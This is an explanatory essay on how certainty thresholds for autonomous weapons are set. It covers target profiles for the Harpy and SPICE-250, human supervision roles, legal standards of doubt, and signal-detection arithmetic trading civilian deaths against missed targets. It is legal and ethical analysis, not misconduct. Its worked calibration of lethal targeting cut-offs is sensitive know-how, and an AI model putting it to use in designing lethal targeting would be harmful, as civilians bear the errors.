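# Engagement thresholds for autonomous weapons: does more machine autonomy reduce or increase harm?

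## What an engagement threshold is and who sets it

An engagement threshold is the level of certainty that a person or a machine must reach before using force. Soldiers have long applied such thresholds without numbers, as when a sentry waits until he can see a rifle before he shoots. A weapon that finds its own targets needs a threshold that a computer can apply, so somebody has to choose how strict it should be or build a machine that works it out. Armed forces, lawyers and campaigners disagree about how strict to make it and about whether a machine should decide. Under a stricter threshold, fewer people are killed by mistake, but more real attackers escape, and they may go on to kill others.

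### From launch to impact

The Harpy, made by Israel Aerospace Industries, is a loitering munition that destroys air-defence radars. It circles over an area until it detects a target, then dives into it. The international lawyer Aurel Sari (2026) describes how it works in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Before launch, people choose the area, load a library of signals from known hostile radars, and set the threshold, which is how certain a match must be before the weapon may attack. The Harpy then flies out and searches for up to two and a half hours. When its receiver picks up a radar signal, the software compares it with the library, in effect scores the match, and checks the score against the threshold. The Harpy dives on the radar if the score is high enough and otherwise keeps circling. If the radar stops transmitting before impact, the weapon breaks off the attack. Nobody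 looks at the particular radar or approves the dive, and the Harpy can attack a radar that nobody knew was there.

The library of signals is a target profile, which describes a type of target. The weapon compares its sensor data with this profile. A 2019 discussion paper on target profiles by Article 36, a British organisation that presses for public scrutiny of new weapons, uses the landmine as its simplest example. A common kind of anti-personnel mine goes off when more than 10 kilograms press on a spring, while an anti-vehicle mine might need more than 150 kilograms. A soldier, a farmer and a cow all fit the 10-kilogram profile, because the mine measures only weight.

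An attack therefore involves two uncertainties, whether the sensor data match the profile and whether an object that matches is a lawful target. A threshold on the score addresses only the first. The second is small for the Harpy because, as Sari points out, the weapon confirms its target by the hostile radar signal, which is the feature that defines the target category. It is larger for the SPICE-250, a guided bomb from the Israeli firm Rafael. The bomb's software learns the characteristics of a target type before the strike and compares them with what its optical sensor detects. Those characteristics are proxies for whatever makes the object a lawful target, so even a very high score is only as good an indication of lawfulness as the proxies are.

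### Weapons that select and software that advises

The U.S. Department of Defense, in *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage ...". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), describes weapons that can "select and engage one or more targets without further human intervention". Neither definition requires artificial intelligence. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, object that such a broad definition covers missile interceptors that have existed for decades, and even landmines. The ICRC counts mines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon excludes them from its directive. International forums have no agreed definition (Congressional Research Service, 2026), but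 many governments and campaigners accept the idea common to both wordings, that once a person activates the weapon, it can find and attack something nobody picked out individually.

A decision-support system is software that recommends targets or strikes to people, who then decide whether to attack. One example is the American programme Project Maven, which detects and classifies objects in drone video and satellite imagery and marks them for human analysts. Sari writes that, by definition, at least one layer of human decision separates such software from any use of force. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Washington research institute CSIS, challenges this boundary and argues for treating the whole chain of software that leads to a strike as a weapon system. The boundary is still worth keeping in a discussion of thresholds because it marks whether a person or a machine applies the final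 threshold.

Three common phrases describe a person's role in an engagement. With a person *in the loop*, someone must approve each engagement before the weapon fires. With a person *on the loop*, the weapon fires unless the person supervising it stops the engagement. *Out of the loop* means that nobody supervises the weapon once it is active, or that nobody could intervene in time.

Sources label these weapons inconsistently. The Pentagon calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it is meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected. The operator may select a particular formation of tanks, but not a model of tank in general. The Pentagon classes weapons with a person on the loop as autonomous and calls them "operator-supervised". *Warfare* (2026), a reference entry on the subject, instead uses "semi-autonomous" for weapons with a person on the loop, and Just Security's *The Pentagon's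 Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes the labels as routinely conflated. The Pentagon's grouping is more useful for discussing thresholds, because the machine applies the threshold whether a person is on the loop or out of it, and a person can at most overrule the machine.

An operator needs time to overrule the weapon. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that has defended American warships since 1980, searches for targets, fires and checks the result without any input from its operator. A sailor may be able to switch it off, but *Warfare* puts it among weapons whose operators cannot monitor and react at close to the machine's speed. The ICRC reports that human operators supervise almost all existing autonomous weapons in real time, and that figure includes this kind of supervision.

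### The two errors

A false engagement is an attack on a person or object that was not a lawful target. A missed target is a lawful target that was present and that the weapon did not engage. Suppose a weapon searches a valley for rocket launchers and scores every vehicle from 0 to 100. A launcher under a camouflage net scores 60, and a lorry carrying drainpipes scores 70. With the threshold at 80, the weapon attacks neither vehicle and so misses the launcher. With the threshold at 50, it attacks both. At 65, it attacks only the lorry, which is the worst of the three outcomes. No threshold gets both vehicles right, because the weapon scores the lorry higher than the launcher.

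Moving the threshold therefore reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To reduce both, designers would have to improve the weapon's sensitivity, which is how well it can tell targets from non-targets wherever the threshold is set. A better camera might do this, as might adding the launcher's wheelbase to the target profile. Article 36 describes the same trade-off in how narrowly the profile is defined. A very narrow profile misses real targets whose sensor data do not quite fit, while a crude one matches things that nobody meant to attack.

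The score in the valley can also be read as a probability only if the system is well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. In a well-calibrated system, about 80 per cent of the vehicles that score 80 are launchers. A commander who orders "90 per cent certainty" from a badly calibrated system has not set the actual risk of error at 10 per cent.

The U.S. Department of Defense's directive defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission's objectives. This expressly rules out preventing false engagements by never firing, because failing to engage a real target can also lead to deaths. If a ship's gun holds fire on a real missile, the crew may die. A camouflaged rocket launcher that a weapon fails to attack may fire on a town that evening, or a commander who is told that the precise weapon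 found nothing may shell the whole valley. But a missed target may also have no consequences, for example if the launcher was out of rockets or its crew were about to desert. How many deaths a strict threshold prevents or causes therefore depends on what happens after the weapon holds its fire, which is much harder to observe than the damage from a strike.

The Pentagon's term "unintended engagement" partly overlaps with false engagement. It covers force against people or objects that commanders did not intend to target, and unacceptable levels of collateral damage. Whether an engagement is false depends on what the target actually was. If an officer orders a strike on a house in the mistaken belief that fighters are inside, the strike is a false engagement even though it hits the intended target.

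### What people set

A "human-set" threshold can be a number that people fix before launch, as with the Harpy. A mine works similarly, with the stiffness of a spring as its threshold. The person who sets the threshold may be far from the battlefield. An engineer who tests an image recogniser may choose the cut-off, while the officer who launches the weapon may choose only whether to launch. Article 36 accepts that commanders need not know the sensor values that trigger an attack, but they do need to understand what those values mean in practice, including which civilian objects would set the weapon off.

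People can also set limits on place, time and target type. The U.S. Department of Defense requires its autonomous weapons to finish engagements within a period and area consistent with the commander's intent, or else break off or get further input from an operator. Such limits change what the weapon encounters without changing the score or the threshold. Article 36 gives the example of a weapon that homes in on the heat of vehicle engines. It may hit only tanks when used against a column in empty desert, but with the same setting it could destroy family cars on a road that civilians share. According to the ICRC, most existing autonomous weapons depend heavily on such limits. Armed forces typically use them against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where no civilians are present, and sometimes put up barriers to keep civilians out. The ICRC also sees a recent trend towards loosening these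 limits. If it continues, avoiding harm to civilians will depend more on the threshold and less on where the weapon is used.

Finally, people may mean that someone approves each shot. That person then sets the threshold by judgement, usually guided by a verbal standard such as "reasonable certainty" and by the legal duty to verify targets. But if software proposes the targets, it has normally already applied a numerical threshold, because it has to rank or filter the candidates before showing a few to a person. The operator can reject doubtful targets but can't approve a strike on a launcher that the software left off the screen. Approval also adds protection only to the extent that the operator checks the targets. An operator with automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking, in effect adopts the software's threshold.

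These arrangements can be combined freely, so comparing "human" and "machine" thresholds means little without specifying the combination. A permissive numerical threshold may endanger nobody if there are strict limits on what the weapon can fire at and where, as with a gun that fires only at fast objects flying towards a ship on the open sea.

### What a machine would set

A machine-set threshold is one the weapon calculates or adjusts itself, based on its estimates of likely outcomes. It might require a closer match when it detects people near the target, and allow a looser one when a missile is seconds from impact.

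People can set a threshold even if it varies. Engineers could write a table in advance, with one figure for the open sea and a higher one for a harbour, and the machine would only look up which applies. The machine sets the threshold when it calculates the figure from its own forecasts of how likely the vehicle is to be a launcher, how many people a strike would kill, and how many the launcher would kill if it survived. Someone must still have specified how much weight the software gives to a bystander's death relative to a missed launcher. Lundgren and Wood hold that machines only "execute processes" and never make decisions in a morally or legally relevant sense. If they are right, "machine-set" is shorthand for a threshold that people set indirectly, through weights and training data, without knowing the figure that will apply to any particular shot.

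A weapon can calculate its threshold by a fixed formula, which engineers can test beforehand, or it can change the formula after launch as it gathers data. Lundgren and Wood think that a weapon able to rewrite its own program in use almost certainly could not go through the testing that armed forces must complete before fielding it. Article 36 would prohibit any system that can change the conditions under which it applies force, a ban that might well cover weapons with a fixed formula too.

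There seems to be no public record of a fielded weapon that sets its own threshold. The closest candidate is the SPICE-250. Sari writes that if its learning means the system adjusts its own profiles or thresholds, the line between applying a human's legal judgement and remaking it becomes blurred. But Rafael describes the learning as happening before the strike, which suggests a profile prepared in advance rather than a threshold that changes in flight. The lack of a public record is only weak evidence that no such weapon exists, since an army that had one would have reasons to keep the details secret. In the known uses of autonomous weapons in war, machines applied thresholds that people gave them, so the evidence on machine-set thresholds has to come mainly from mathematics and experiments.

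### Fewer deaths, and whose

People often confuse two questions: which arrangement leads to fewer wrongful deaths, and whether a clear answer would settle what governments should allow. Someone could accept that a machine-set threshold would lead to fewer bystander deaths and still oppose it because they think a human should exercise judgement before anyone dies. Another person might care only about the number of deaths, and oppose the same weapon because they expect it to kill more bystanders.

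The count of harm has to include soldiers as well as civilians. Soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight are no longer lawful targets, but Article 36 warns that a weapon built to recognise soldiers could strike them anyway. A profile based on body heat or uniform still fits a soldier after he surrenders. The count also has to include an army's own troops and allies. When the White House ordered a quick revision of the Pentagon's directive in June 2026, US senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the Secretary of Defense about the risks to American service members, allies and partners. In the letter, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), he warns of "friendly fire and civilian harm".

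Some deaths result from neither error. For example, a weapon can correctly identify a launcher parked beside a house, strike it, and kill the family inside. The law permits some such deaths and forbids others, depending on the military gain. Requiring more certainty about the launcher would not save the family. A system that estimated the consequences of each strike might not fire, if its estimates were good.

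Deaths that follow from a missed target are harder to weigh. The harm to the victims is the same as if the weapon had killed them, but the enemy did, and many people think it worse to kill a bystander than to fail to stop someone else from doing so. The right threshold depends heavily on how much worse it is, which can't be determined by measuring the weapon.

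## How certain the law requires an attacker to be

The law of armed conflict does not set a numerical standard for how certain an attacker must be, or for how much worse it is to kill a bystander than to miss an enemy. Its main rules on these questions come from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States never joined the treaty but accepts most of these rules as customary law, which binds states even if they have not joined the treaty.

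### The treaty rules

Under Article 50, a person whose status is in doubt "shall be considered to be a civilian". Article 52 creates a similar presumption for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship. Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is lawful. Feasible means practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. A commander may consider the danger to a patrol sent for a closer look, or whether the only available drone is needed elsewhere.

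The rule of proportionality, in Articles 51 and 57, protects bystanders when the target is lawful. It forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". An attacker therefore has to forecast both the harm and the advantage, but the treaty does not specify how much harm a given advantage can justify.

In *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (2019), the law professor Michael Schmitt and the US Army lawyer Michael Schauss argue against reading Article 50 literally. A literal reading would stop almost every attack, because some doubt nearly always remains. Schmitt and Schauss write that states have never fought that way and that the records of the conference that drafted the treaty do not support such a reading. The delegates argued over how soldiers would apply the presumption and left "doubt" undefined.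 They rejected a proposal from Belgium and Britain to end the presumption once there were "reasonable grounds" to suppose that a person was about to commit a hostile act.

The delegates also weakened the duty to verify. One draft said that attackers "shall ensure" that their targets were military, but Britain objected that this absolute obligation was unrealistic, as Sari recounts. The final text requires attackers to make an effort to verify their targets but does not require them to be right. A false engagement therefore does not always break the law, and an attacker who fires on mere suspicion may break it even if he hits a real enemy.

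Sari compares the standards that governments have since set. Norway allows an attack if the target is more likely than not to be lawful. France and Spain require reasonable certainty. Britain gives a person the benefit of the doubt only when the doubt is "substantial", and the United States requires an honest belief based on more than speculation. A stricter standard appears in a commentary the ICRC published in 1987, under which planners should seek more information even if there is only slight doubt. Many lawyers consider this unrealistic. Only Norway's standard converts directly into a number, anything above 50 per cent. This is a low threshold, because an army that attacked people who were each 51 per cent likely to be fighters would be wrong about nearly half of them.

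### A fixed minimum or a sliding scale

The legal scholar Adil Haque argues for a minimum level of certainty that no military advantage can override. His *Killing in the Fog of War* (2012) proposes that soldiers may not deliberately kill anyone unless they reasonably believe that the person is a combatant. In a later book, Haque says this requires evidence that the person is a lawful target to clearly outweigh the evidence that he is not, and to be strong enough to justify forming a belief at all.

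Above this minimum, Haque lets the required certainty vary with the danger. Schmitt and Schauss summarise his example of a soldier who sees three armed men. If the men are not threatening anyone at the moment, the soldier must be "reasonably convinced", Haque's highest level, that they are insurgents. If they seem about to attack a similar number of people, he need only be "reasonably confident". If they seem about to attack a much larger number, reasonable belief is enough. The requirement rises steeply as the danger falls because Haque thinks it worse to kill an innocent person than to spare someone who then kills. He also expects soldiers either to accept the risks needed to reach the required certainty or to hold their fire.

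Haque's target is what he calls the "Balancing Approach", in which the required certainty simply rises and falls with the military and humanitarian stakes. He attributes it to leading states, scholars and practitioners, and argues that it would let soldiers deliberately kill people who are almost certainly civilians. Schmitt and Schauss later set out a version of the approach as a formula. An attacker has sufficiently identified a target when

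V(effect) × P(effect) > V(harm) × P(harm)

The left side contains the value of the attack's intended effect and the probability of achieving it. The right side contains the weight of the harm if the target turns out to be civilian and the probability of causing that harm. The probability of achieving the intended effect is a product of three quantities. For a strike on an insurgent commander in a building, these are the chance that he is there, the chance that the bomb kills him, and how far his death would disrupt his forces. Live video of him walking in raises the first, concrete walls lower the second, and a capable deputy lowers the third.

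A simple example illustrates Haque's worry. Suppose an officer gives the commander's death ten times the weight of a bystander's, and assumes that the strike will kill whoever is there and that losing the commander will have its full effect. If the man in the building is only 10 per cent likely to be the commander, the left side of the formula is 10 × 0.1 = 1 and the right side is 1 × 0.9 = 0.9, so the formula favours killing a man who is 90 per cent likely to be a civilian. If a deputy would take over and the death would achieve only a fifth of the effect, the officer would need to be more than a third certain that the man is the commander.

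Schmitt and Schauss have a partial answer. They offer the formula as a way of thinking, warn against using it as a calculation, and accept that speculation never justifies an attack. But good evidence can leave only a one-in-ten chance that a given man is the target, for example if intercepted calls place the commander among ten men who look alike. Haque's minimum would protect the other nine, but a ban on speculation might not.

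Their own objection is that Haque brings moral philosophy into the law. They think state practice and the ICRC's own writing are closer to a sliding scale. ICRC guidance from 2009 ties the standard of doubt to "the level of certainty that can reasonably be achieved in the circumstances", including the urgency and the harm a mistake would do. Proportionality works similarly, since a larger military advantage can justify more civilian harm. Their account is more convincing than Haque's as a description of current law, though his offers better protection against an officer or engineer who overrates a target.

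Others fall between these positions. Geoffrey Corn, another law professor, borrows standards from American search-and-seizure law. He would accept reasonable suspicion for enemy soldiers and equipment, probable cause for normally civilian objects, and a preponderance of the evidence for civilians who have joined the fighting. He would require something like clear and convincing proof for irregular fighters far from any battlefield. Ferzan (2019), in *Deontological Distinction in War*, supports a fixed minimum, as Haque does, but sets it at a preponderance of the evidence, partly because a test based on what a soldier believes has conceptual and practical problems. Her standard would also be easier to apply to a machine, which may have no beliefs to examine.

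The U.S. Department of Defense revised its Law of War Manual in 2023, bringing it closer to the treaty. In the 2015 edition, the department had asserted that under customary law "no legal presumption of civilian status exists for persons or objects". After years of criticism from lawyers, including Schmitt, it now requires commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. In *Handling Uncertainty in the Law of Attack* (Articles of War, 2023), Schmitt welcomed the change and found it consistent with the treaty's rules on doubt, which bind its 174 parties.

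The change affects a soldier's starting assumption more than how much evidence he needs. The revised manual still allows an attack despite "some doubt", provided that the commander acts in good faith on the information available and takes feasible steps to verify the target. What counts as reasonable may depend on the time available, the danger to civilians from a mistake, the danger to friendly forces and the expected military advantage. The certainty required therefore varies with the circumstances, but the default is to hold fire. A weapon that attacked only what matched a target profile would be consistent with that default, at least in form, while one programmed to attack anything it could not recognise as civilian would reverse it.

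### Reasonable certainty and near certainty

American forces in Afghanistan and Iraq had to obtain "positive identification" before attacking, which their rules defined as reasonable certainty that the target was a legitimate military one. Israel reported using the same standard in the 2014 war in Gaza. Schmitt and Schauss dislike the word "positive" because it suggests a fixed level of certainty that the law does not set. John Merriam, a US Army lawyer, makes a similar point in a passage quoted in Just Security's *"Reasonable Certainty" vs "Near Certainty" in Military Targeting*. A reasonable judgement may come close to certainty for a senior commander with good intelligence and plenty of time, but a soldier who must decide quickly, with few sources of information, needs much less certainty.

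Near certainty is a stricter standard that comes from American policy. In 2013, the Obama administration required officials to be nearly certain, before a counterterrorism strike outside areas of active hostilities, that the target was present and that no non-combatant would be injured or killed. The first Trump administration reportedly lowered the standard for the target's presence to reasonable certainty, still required near certainty that civilians would not be harmed, and allowed exceptions for particular operations and areas.

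These conditions cover different mistakes. An official can be right that a particular man is in a house but wrong that he is a terrorist. If everyone in the house is an enemy fighter, the law does not require the named man to be among them. The condition on civilian harm is stricter than proportionality, which permits some expected civilian deaths. It may also cover cases where an innocent man was listed by mistake, since being nearly certain that no civilian will die requires being nearly certain that the target is not a civilian.

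Just Security argues that the legal duty may stay the same even if the policy is relaxed. If commanders have weeks to decide, several chances to strike and no threat to their own forces, attacking with less than a very high level of certainty may be unreasonable under the law itself. The same legal standard can therefore require more certainty from a planner in Washington than from a patrol under fire. An autonomous weapon's designers would have to decide which of the two it resembles, since it may have only seconds to act, like the patrol, while the people who set its threshold have months.

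### Turning the words into a number

Suppose engineers decide that reasonable certainty means a score of 0.9, and program a weapon to attack enemy trucks and fighters that score at least that high. The weapon gives 0.9 to both a truck on an empty road near the front and a man on a market street. In testing, half of all the images showed real targets, and nine out of ten images that scored 0.9 did. That score was therefore nine times as common among targets as among everything else.

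If four in five trucks on the road belong to the enemy, the odds that this one does are 4 to 1 before the score is taken into account. The score multiplies those odds by nine, to 36 to 1, which is a probability of about 97 per cent. If one man in 200 in the market is a fighter, the odds start at 1 to 199 and rise to 9 to 199, or about 4 per cent. With the same score, the truck is almost certainly a target and the man is almost certainly a civilian, because the software was calibrated for the test images and not for the road or the market.

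The engineers could recalibrate for each place, so that a score of 0.9 meant a 90% probability in both. Attacking the man would then meet Norway's test. If he posed no immediate threat, Haque would probably still forbid the attack, since he generally demands conclusive reason in targeted killings of such people. For Schmitt and Schauss, the answer would depend on how important the man was. A one-in-ten chance of killing the wrong person does not seem to meet the American standard of near certainty, although the American policies gave no percentage.

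A vehicle can also match the profile without being a lawful target. The ICRC warns about ordinary utility trucks that soldiers have taken over, which are lawful targets only while they serve the military. Civilians may be fleeing in trucks of the same shape. People are even harder to classify. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a base. He remains protected if he means to sell them for himself, but if he is taking them to help the other side, he loses his protection while he does so. A camera would record the same theft in either case. Sensors may also confuse a soldier who is putting down his rifle to surrender with one who is about to raise it.

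The ICRC concludes that nobody can reduce such judgements to numerical values in a target profile. This goes a little too far, since a number can represent how often people who look and move a certain way turn out to be fighters. But to calculate it, engineers would need to know the true status of many people in similar scenes, which is hard to establish in a war.

The score also leaves out bystanders, so in the market the weapon would need an estimate of how many shoppers the blast would hit and a judgement about whether killing the man would justify harming them.

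A programmed threshold also applies to every attack the weapon makes. An officer under fire might accept a one-in-ten chance of error once, but a weapon that carried out a thousand attacks, each with that chance of error, would make about a hundred false engagements. The legal tests apply to each attack separately, so they do not directly address whether an army may adopt a policy expected to produce that many errors.

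Charles Trumbull, a former State Department lawyer, considers a similar problem in Articles of War's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025). His imaginary drone recognises 99 per cent of enemy armoured vehicles but also attacks one in ten of the school buses it detects. The harm depends on how many of each it encounters. If it encountered ten armoured vehicles and a hundred buses, it would attack about ten of each. Trumbull would let commanders fly it at night, when the buses are likely to be empty, keep it 500 feet from schools, and use a smaller warhead in towns. The drone would then encounter fewer buses, and its mistakes would kill fewer people.

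Such limits suit the law better than a single number, because the law requires judgement about particular circumstances. A fixed threshold of 0.9 would be needlessly strict against some targets and reckless against others. A threshold set by the machine would vary with the circumstances, and would look much like Schmitt and Schauss's formula. But they consider it impossible to express the value of an attack's effect mathematically. Their reading of the law therefore gives engineers no usable inputs, even though its form fits such a weapon best.

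### Who has to verify the target

Sari accepts that the required certainty varies with the circumstances, and calls the search for a fixed threshold misconceived. His own question is which parts of verification a machine may carry out, and when. He divides the duty in Article 57 into four elements:

- **Gathering information** about the possible target and its surroundings.
- **Assessing reliability**, which means judging how far to trust that information.
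- **Legal characterisation**, which means deciding whether the facts make something a lawful target.
- **Individuation**, which means confirming that the thing about to be hit is the thing that the other steps were about.

In a conventional planned attack, these steps take days or weeks. Analysts assemble a file on a building, others check their sources, and a headquarters with legal advice approves the building as a target based on the file. As the last step, the crew confirms that the building in front of them is the one in the file and that the information is still correct. Britain's manual gives the example of an enemy headquarters that stops being a military objective once the unit moves elsewhere. The attacker must check again even if that building is on an approved list.

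This is why Sari thinks the duty continues after an autonomous weapon is activated. Article 57 refers to "the objectives to be attacked", which he reads as the particular people or objects that force will hit. An operator can know that rocket launchers are lawful targets without knowing whether the shape on a sensor is a launcher or a lorry. He finds the same reading in the treaty's drafts, in military manuals and in court decisions. In a case about the siege of Sarajevo, for example, an international appeals chamber looked at the people targeted in specific incidents and refused to judge attacks by the character of the zones where they took place. If a weapon will find its own target, its operator cannot identify the particular person or object at launch, so part of the duty remains and the weapon has to perform it.

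The operator of the radar-hunting Harpy completes the legal characterisation before launch by choosing the signals and the threshold. The munition handles the other three elements, in whole or in part. Its share is still modest, partly because it attacks at once, leaving no time for the facts to change.

Sari then imagines a weapon based on the SPICE-250 that searches an area for both mobile air defences and artillery. People still choose the categories, profiles and threshold, but the weapon classifies objects by learned proxies, ranks those that qualify, divides its attacks among them and tracks each one until impact. It therefore performs a larger share of the duty than the Harpy does, and its tracking has to keep the individuation valid over time.

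Nobody can complete the proportionality assessment, which compares civilian harm with military advantage, until the weapon has picked a target either, because both depend on what and where the target is. Sari sees three ways to comply. The weapon can send its data to a person, which slows the attack. It can make the assessment itself, which he thinks current AI is not sophisticated enough to do. Or it can break off the attack whenever it detects a risk to civilians, which makes it much less useful and may still leave civilian property at risk.

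The ICRC holds that people must complete the legal assessment before they activate an autonomous weapon, because nobody intervenes afterwards. It accepts that machines may perform technical tasks, but insists that people must determine whether an attack is lawful. Their assessment has to cover every strike that the weapon might make throughout its area and period of operation. The ICRC treats each attack as beginning at activation, and points to a treaty that applies several similar rules from the moment someone lays a mine. Commanders can anticipate every possible strike only if they keep the conditions simple, so the ICRC wants tight limits on targets, places and times.

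Sari replies that if people must complete every legal assessment before launch, and individuation cannot happen before launch, then no autonomous weapon can ever be lawful. A few scholars accept that conclusion, but the ICRC and most governments do not. The alternative is to allow machines to carry out some legal assessments. Article 57 addresses the people who plan or decide on an attack, and Sari finds nothing in it that dictates what tools they use. In his view, a weapon that holds fire below its threshold is applying the presumption of civilian status. Whether the threshold is high enough is a separate question about the design.

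In his view, commanders must do everything feasible to verify a target, so they have to involve people wherever people can do this more reliably than the machine, other things being equal. They may leave all four elements to the machine only if it can verify targets "above the threshold of doubt" and the military benefit outweighs the likely humanitarian harm. Leaving people out could be justified if involving them would cause a delay that destroyed the military advantage.

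Sari's reading better explains how a weapon like the Harpy can comply with a duty to verify particular targets. The ICRC could answer that a commander who sends a weapon to a place where only warships can trigger it has already done the necessary verification, and in such simple settings the two views permit much the same weapons. They disagree about the market street, where the ICRC would prohibit autonomous weapons because nobody can foresee whom they would strike. Sari would ask how well the weapon performs there, but his test depends on a threshold of doubt that the law does not specify and that he says nobody can fix in general. In practice, whoever chooses the 0.9 threshold would settle much of the legal question before the weapon is launched.

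## The mathematics of strict and loose thresholds

Anyone who sets a threshold decides, in effect, how many missed targets are as bad as one dead civilian. Signal detection theory makes that judgment explicit. Researchers developed it in the 1940s for decisions based on noisy measurements and have since applied it to radar, medical images and factory inspection. It shows how many errors of each kind a threshold will produce and, once someone has said how bad each error is, which threshold does the least harm.

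### Two overlapping curves

Suppose a weapon scores every object it finds by how much that object looks like a target. Most civilians score close to the civilian average and a few score far above or below it, so a graph of their scores forms a bell curve. The targets' scores form a second bell curve with a higher average. The curves overlap because some civilians look more like targets than some targets do.

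The distance between the two peaks is the weapon's sensitivity. Engineers write it as d′ ("d-prime") and measure it in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores spread. If d′ is 0, the curves coincide and the score is useless. The curves overlap heavily when d′ is 1 and only a little when it is 3.

The threshold, or cut-off, is a vertical line through both curves, and the weapon attacks everything to the right of it. The part of the civilian curve to the right of the line represents false engagements, and the part of the target curve to the left represents missed targets.

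To find the best place for the line, compare the two options for a single object. Attacking has an expected cost equal to the chance that the object is civilian times the cost of a false engagement. Holding fire has an expected cost equal to the chance that it is a target times the cost of missing it. The weapon should attack when the first figure is lower, which is essentially the comparison in Schmitt and Schauss's formula. In *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (2020), Meyer and Kuchar give the standard result. The weapon should attack if the object's score is at least β times as common among targets as among civilians, where

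β = ((1 − P) / P) × (cost of a false engagement ÷ cost of a missed target)

and P is the share of objects that are targets. Each cost is the difference between the wrong decision and the right one, so the cost of a missed target includes whatever an army would have gained by hitting it.

The first part of the formula makes the threshold stricter where targets are rare. If one man in 200 in a market is a fighter, this part equals 199. The second part contains the value judgement about how bad a false engagement is compared with a missed target, which also determines how certain the weapon must be. If the two errors are equally bad, the weapon should attack anything more than 50 per cent likely to be a target, which is Norway's legal test. Requiring 90 per cent certainty implies that a false engagement is nine times as bad as a missed target, and requiring 99 per cent implies that it is 99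 times as bad.

### A thousand objects

In a hypothetical example, a weapon scores 1,000 people, of whom 200 are targets and 800 are civilians. The average score is 0 for civilians and 2 for targets, and d′ is 2. Each attack kills only the person attacked.

The loose threshold uses values from *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018), in which one object in five is a target and a false engagement counts two thirds as much as a missed target. β is therefore 4 × 2/3, or about 2.7, which puts the cut-off at 1.49. The strict threshold has a cut-off of 2.33. The last two columns add the civilians the weapon kills to those killed later because it missed targets.

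| Sensitivity and cut-off | Civilians hit | Targets hit | Targets missed | Total civilian deaths if each missed target costs 0.3 civilian lives | Total if each costs 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d′ = 2, cut-off 1.49 | 54 | 139 | 61 | 73 | 146 |
| d′ = 2, cut-off 2.33 | 8 | 74 | 126 | 46 | 197 |
| d′ = 3, cut-off 2.33 | 8 | 150 | 50 | 23 | 83 |

With a d′ of 2, the strict cut-off spares about 47 civilians and misses 65 more targets. It lowers total civilian deaths only if each extra missed target later leads to fewer than about 0.7 civilian deaths on average. Someone who thinks killing a civilian is twice as bad as letting an enemy kill one would prefer the strict cut-off as long as that average stayed below about 1.4.

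As the threshold tightens, it saves fewer civilians for each additional target missed. To attack only people who are at least 90 per cent likely to be targets, the weapon would need a cut-off of about 2.8, and it would then hit two civilians and 43 targets. Compared with the cut-off of 2.33, this saves about six more civilians but misses 31 more targets, so it is worthwhile only if missing each of those targets leads to fewer than about 0.2 civilian deaths.

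The loose cut-off has a legal problem whatever the totals. A person who scores exactly 1.49 is only 40 per cent likely to be a target, so the weapon would sometimes attack people who are probably civilians, which would fail even Norway's test. With the strict cut-off of 2.33, everyone the weapon attacks is at least 78 per cent likely to be a target.

A weapon that is better at telling targets from civilians avoids most of the dilemma. With a d′ of 3 and the strict cut-off, it hits as few civilians as the less accurate weapon does with the strict cut-off, and more targets than that weapon does with the loose one. It therefore does better than that weapon does with either cut-off, however many lives are lost for each missed target.

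### When the share of targets changes

The strongest mathematical argument for a machine-set threshold is that the best cut-off depends on where the weapon is. If the first weapon, with a d′ of 2 and a cut-off of 1.49, flew on to a district where only 20 people in 1,000 are targets, it would hit about 67 civilians and 14 targets. If it recalculated β for that district, the cut-off would rise to 2.74, and it would hit about three civilians and five targets.

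People could programme the same adjustment in advance if they knew where the weapon would go. When they make the decisions themselves, they tend to move their cut-offs less than the formula requires. Meyer and Kuchar describe this pattern across studies of tasks that include military target detection.

The same formula loosens the threshold where targets are common. In an area with 800 targets and 200 civilians, it would lower the cut-off to about 0.1, and the weapon would kill 92 civilians instead of 14. It would also miss 23 targets instead of 244, so total harm would fall under the assumed weights for the two kinds of error. But nearly half of the civilians would die, most of them because they were in an area with many targets. Haque's fixed minimum of certainty would rule this out, and engineers could build in such a minimum while still letting the machine apply a stricter threshold.

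The weapon would also need a good estimate of the share of targets. If its software estimated 80 per cent in the district where the true share was 2 per cent, the weapon would use the cut-off of 0.1 there and kill about 450 of the 980 civilians. A fixed threshold avoids this failure but also loses the benefit of adjusting to each district.

### How strictness can add deaths

The break-even figure of 0.7 covers every later death that a hit would have prevented, whether the spared attackers or the army causes it.

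Suppose a commander shells the 65 extra targets that the strict threshold left alive, and each barrage kills one civilian. The shelling kills 65 civilians, more than the 47 whom the threshold saved. These deaths would not occur if he had no other weapon or was willing to leave those targets alone.

A strict threshold can also delay a strike until it would kill more civilians. For example, a vehicle on an empty road might have a 70 per cent chance of being a rocket launcher and a 30 per cent chance of being a civilian vehicle with only a driver inside. In ten minutes it will park in a village, where a closer view would raise the probability of a launcher to 95 per cent, but the blast would kill two bystanders. The expected civilian toll is 0.3 on the road and just over two in the village. A rule requiring 90 per cent certainty allows only the strike in the village, unless a separate rule on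 bystanders prevents it.

Waiting can just as easily save lives. The vehicle might turn away from the village, or a second look might show drainpipes. A machine can also wait longer than a soldier because it has no life to protect.

### More strikes

Total harm is the number of strikes multiplied by the average harm per strike. If a new system halves the false engagements per strike but an army carries out three times as many strikes, total false engagements rise by half, because 0.5 × 3 = 1.5.

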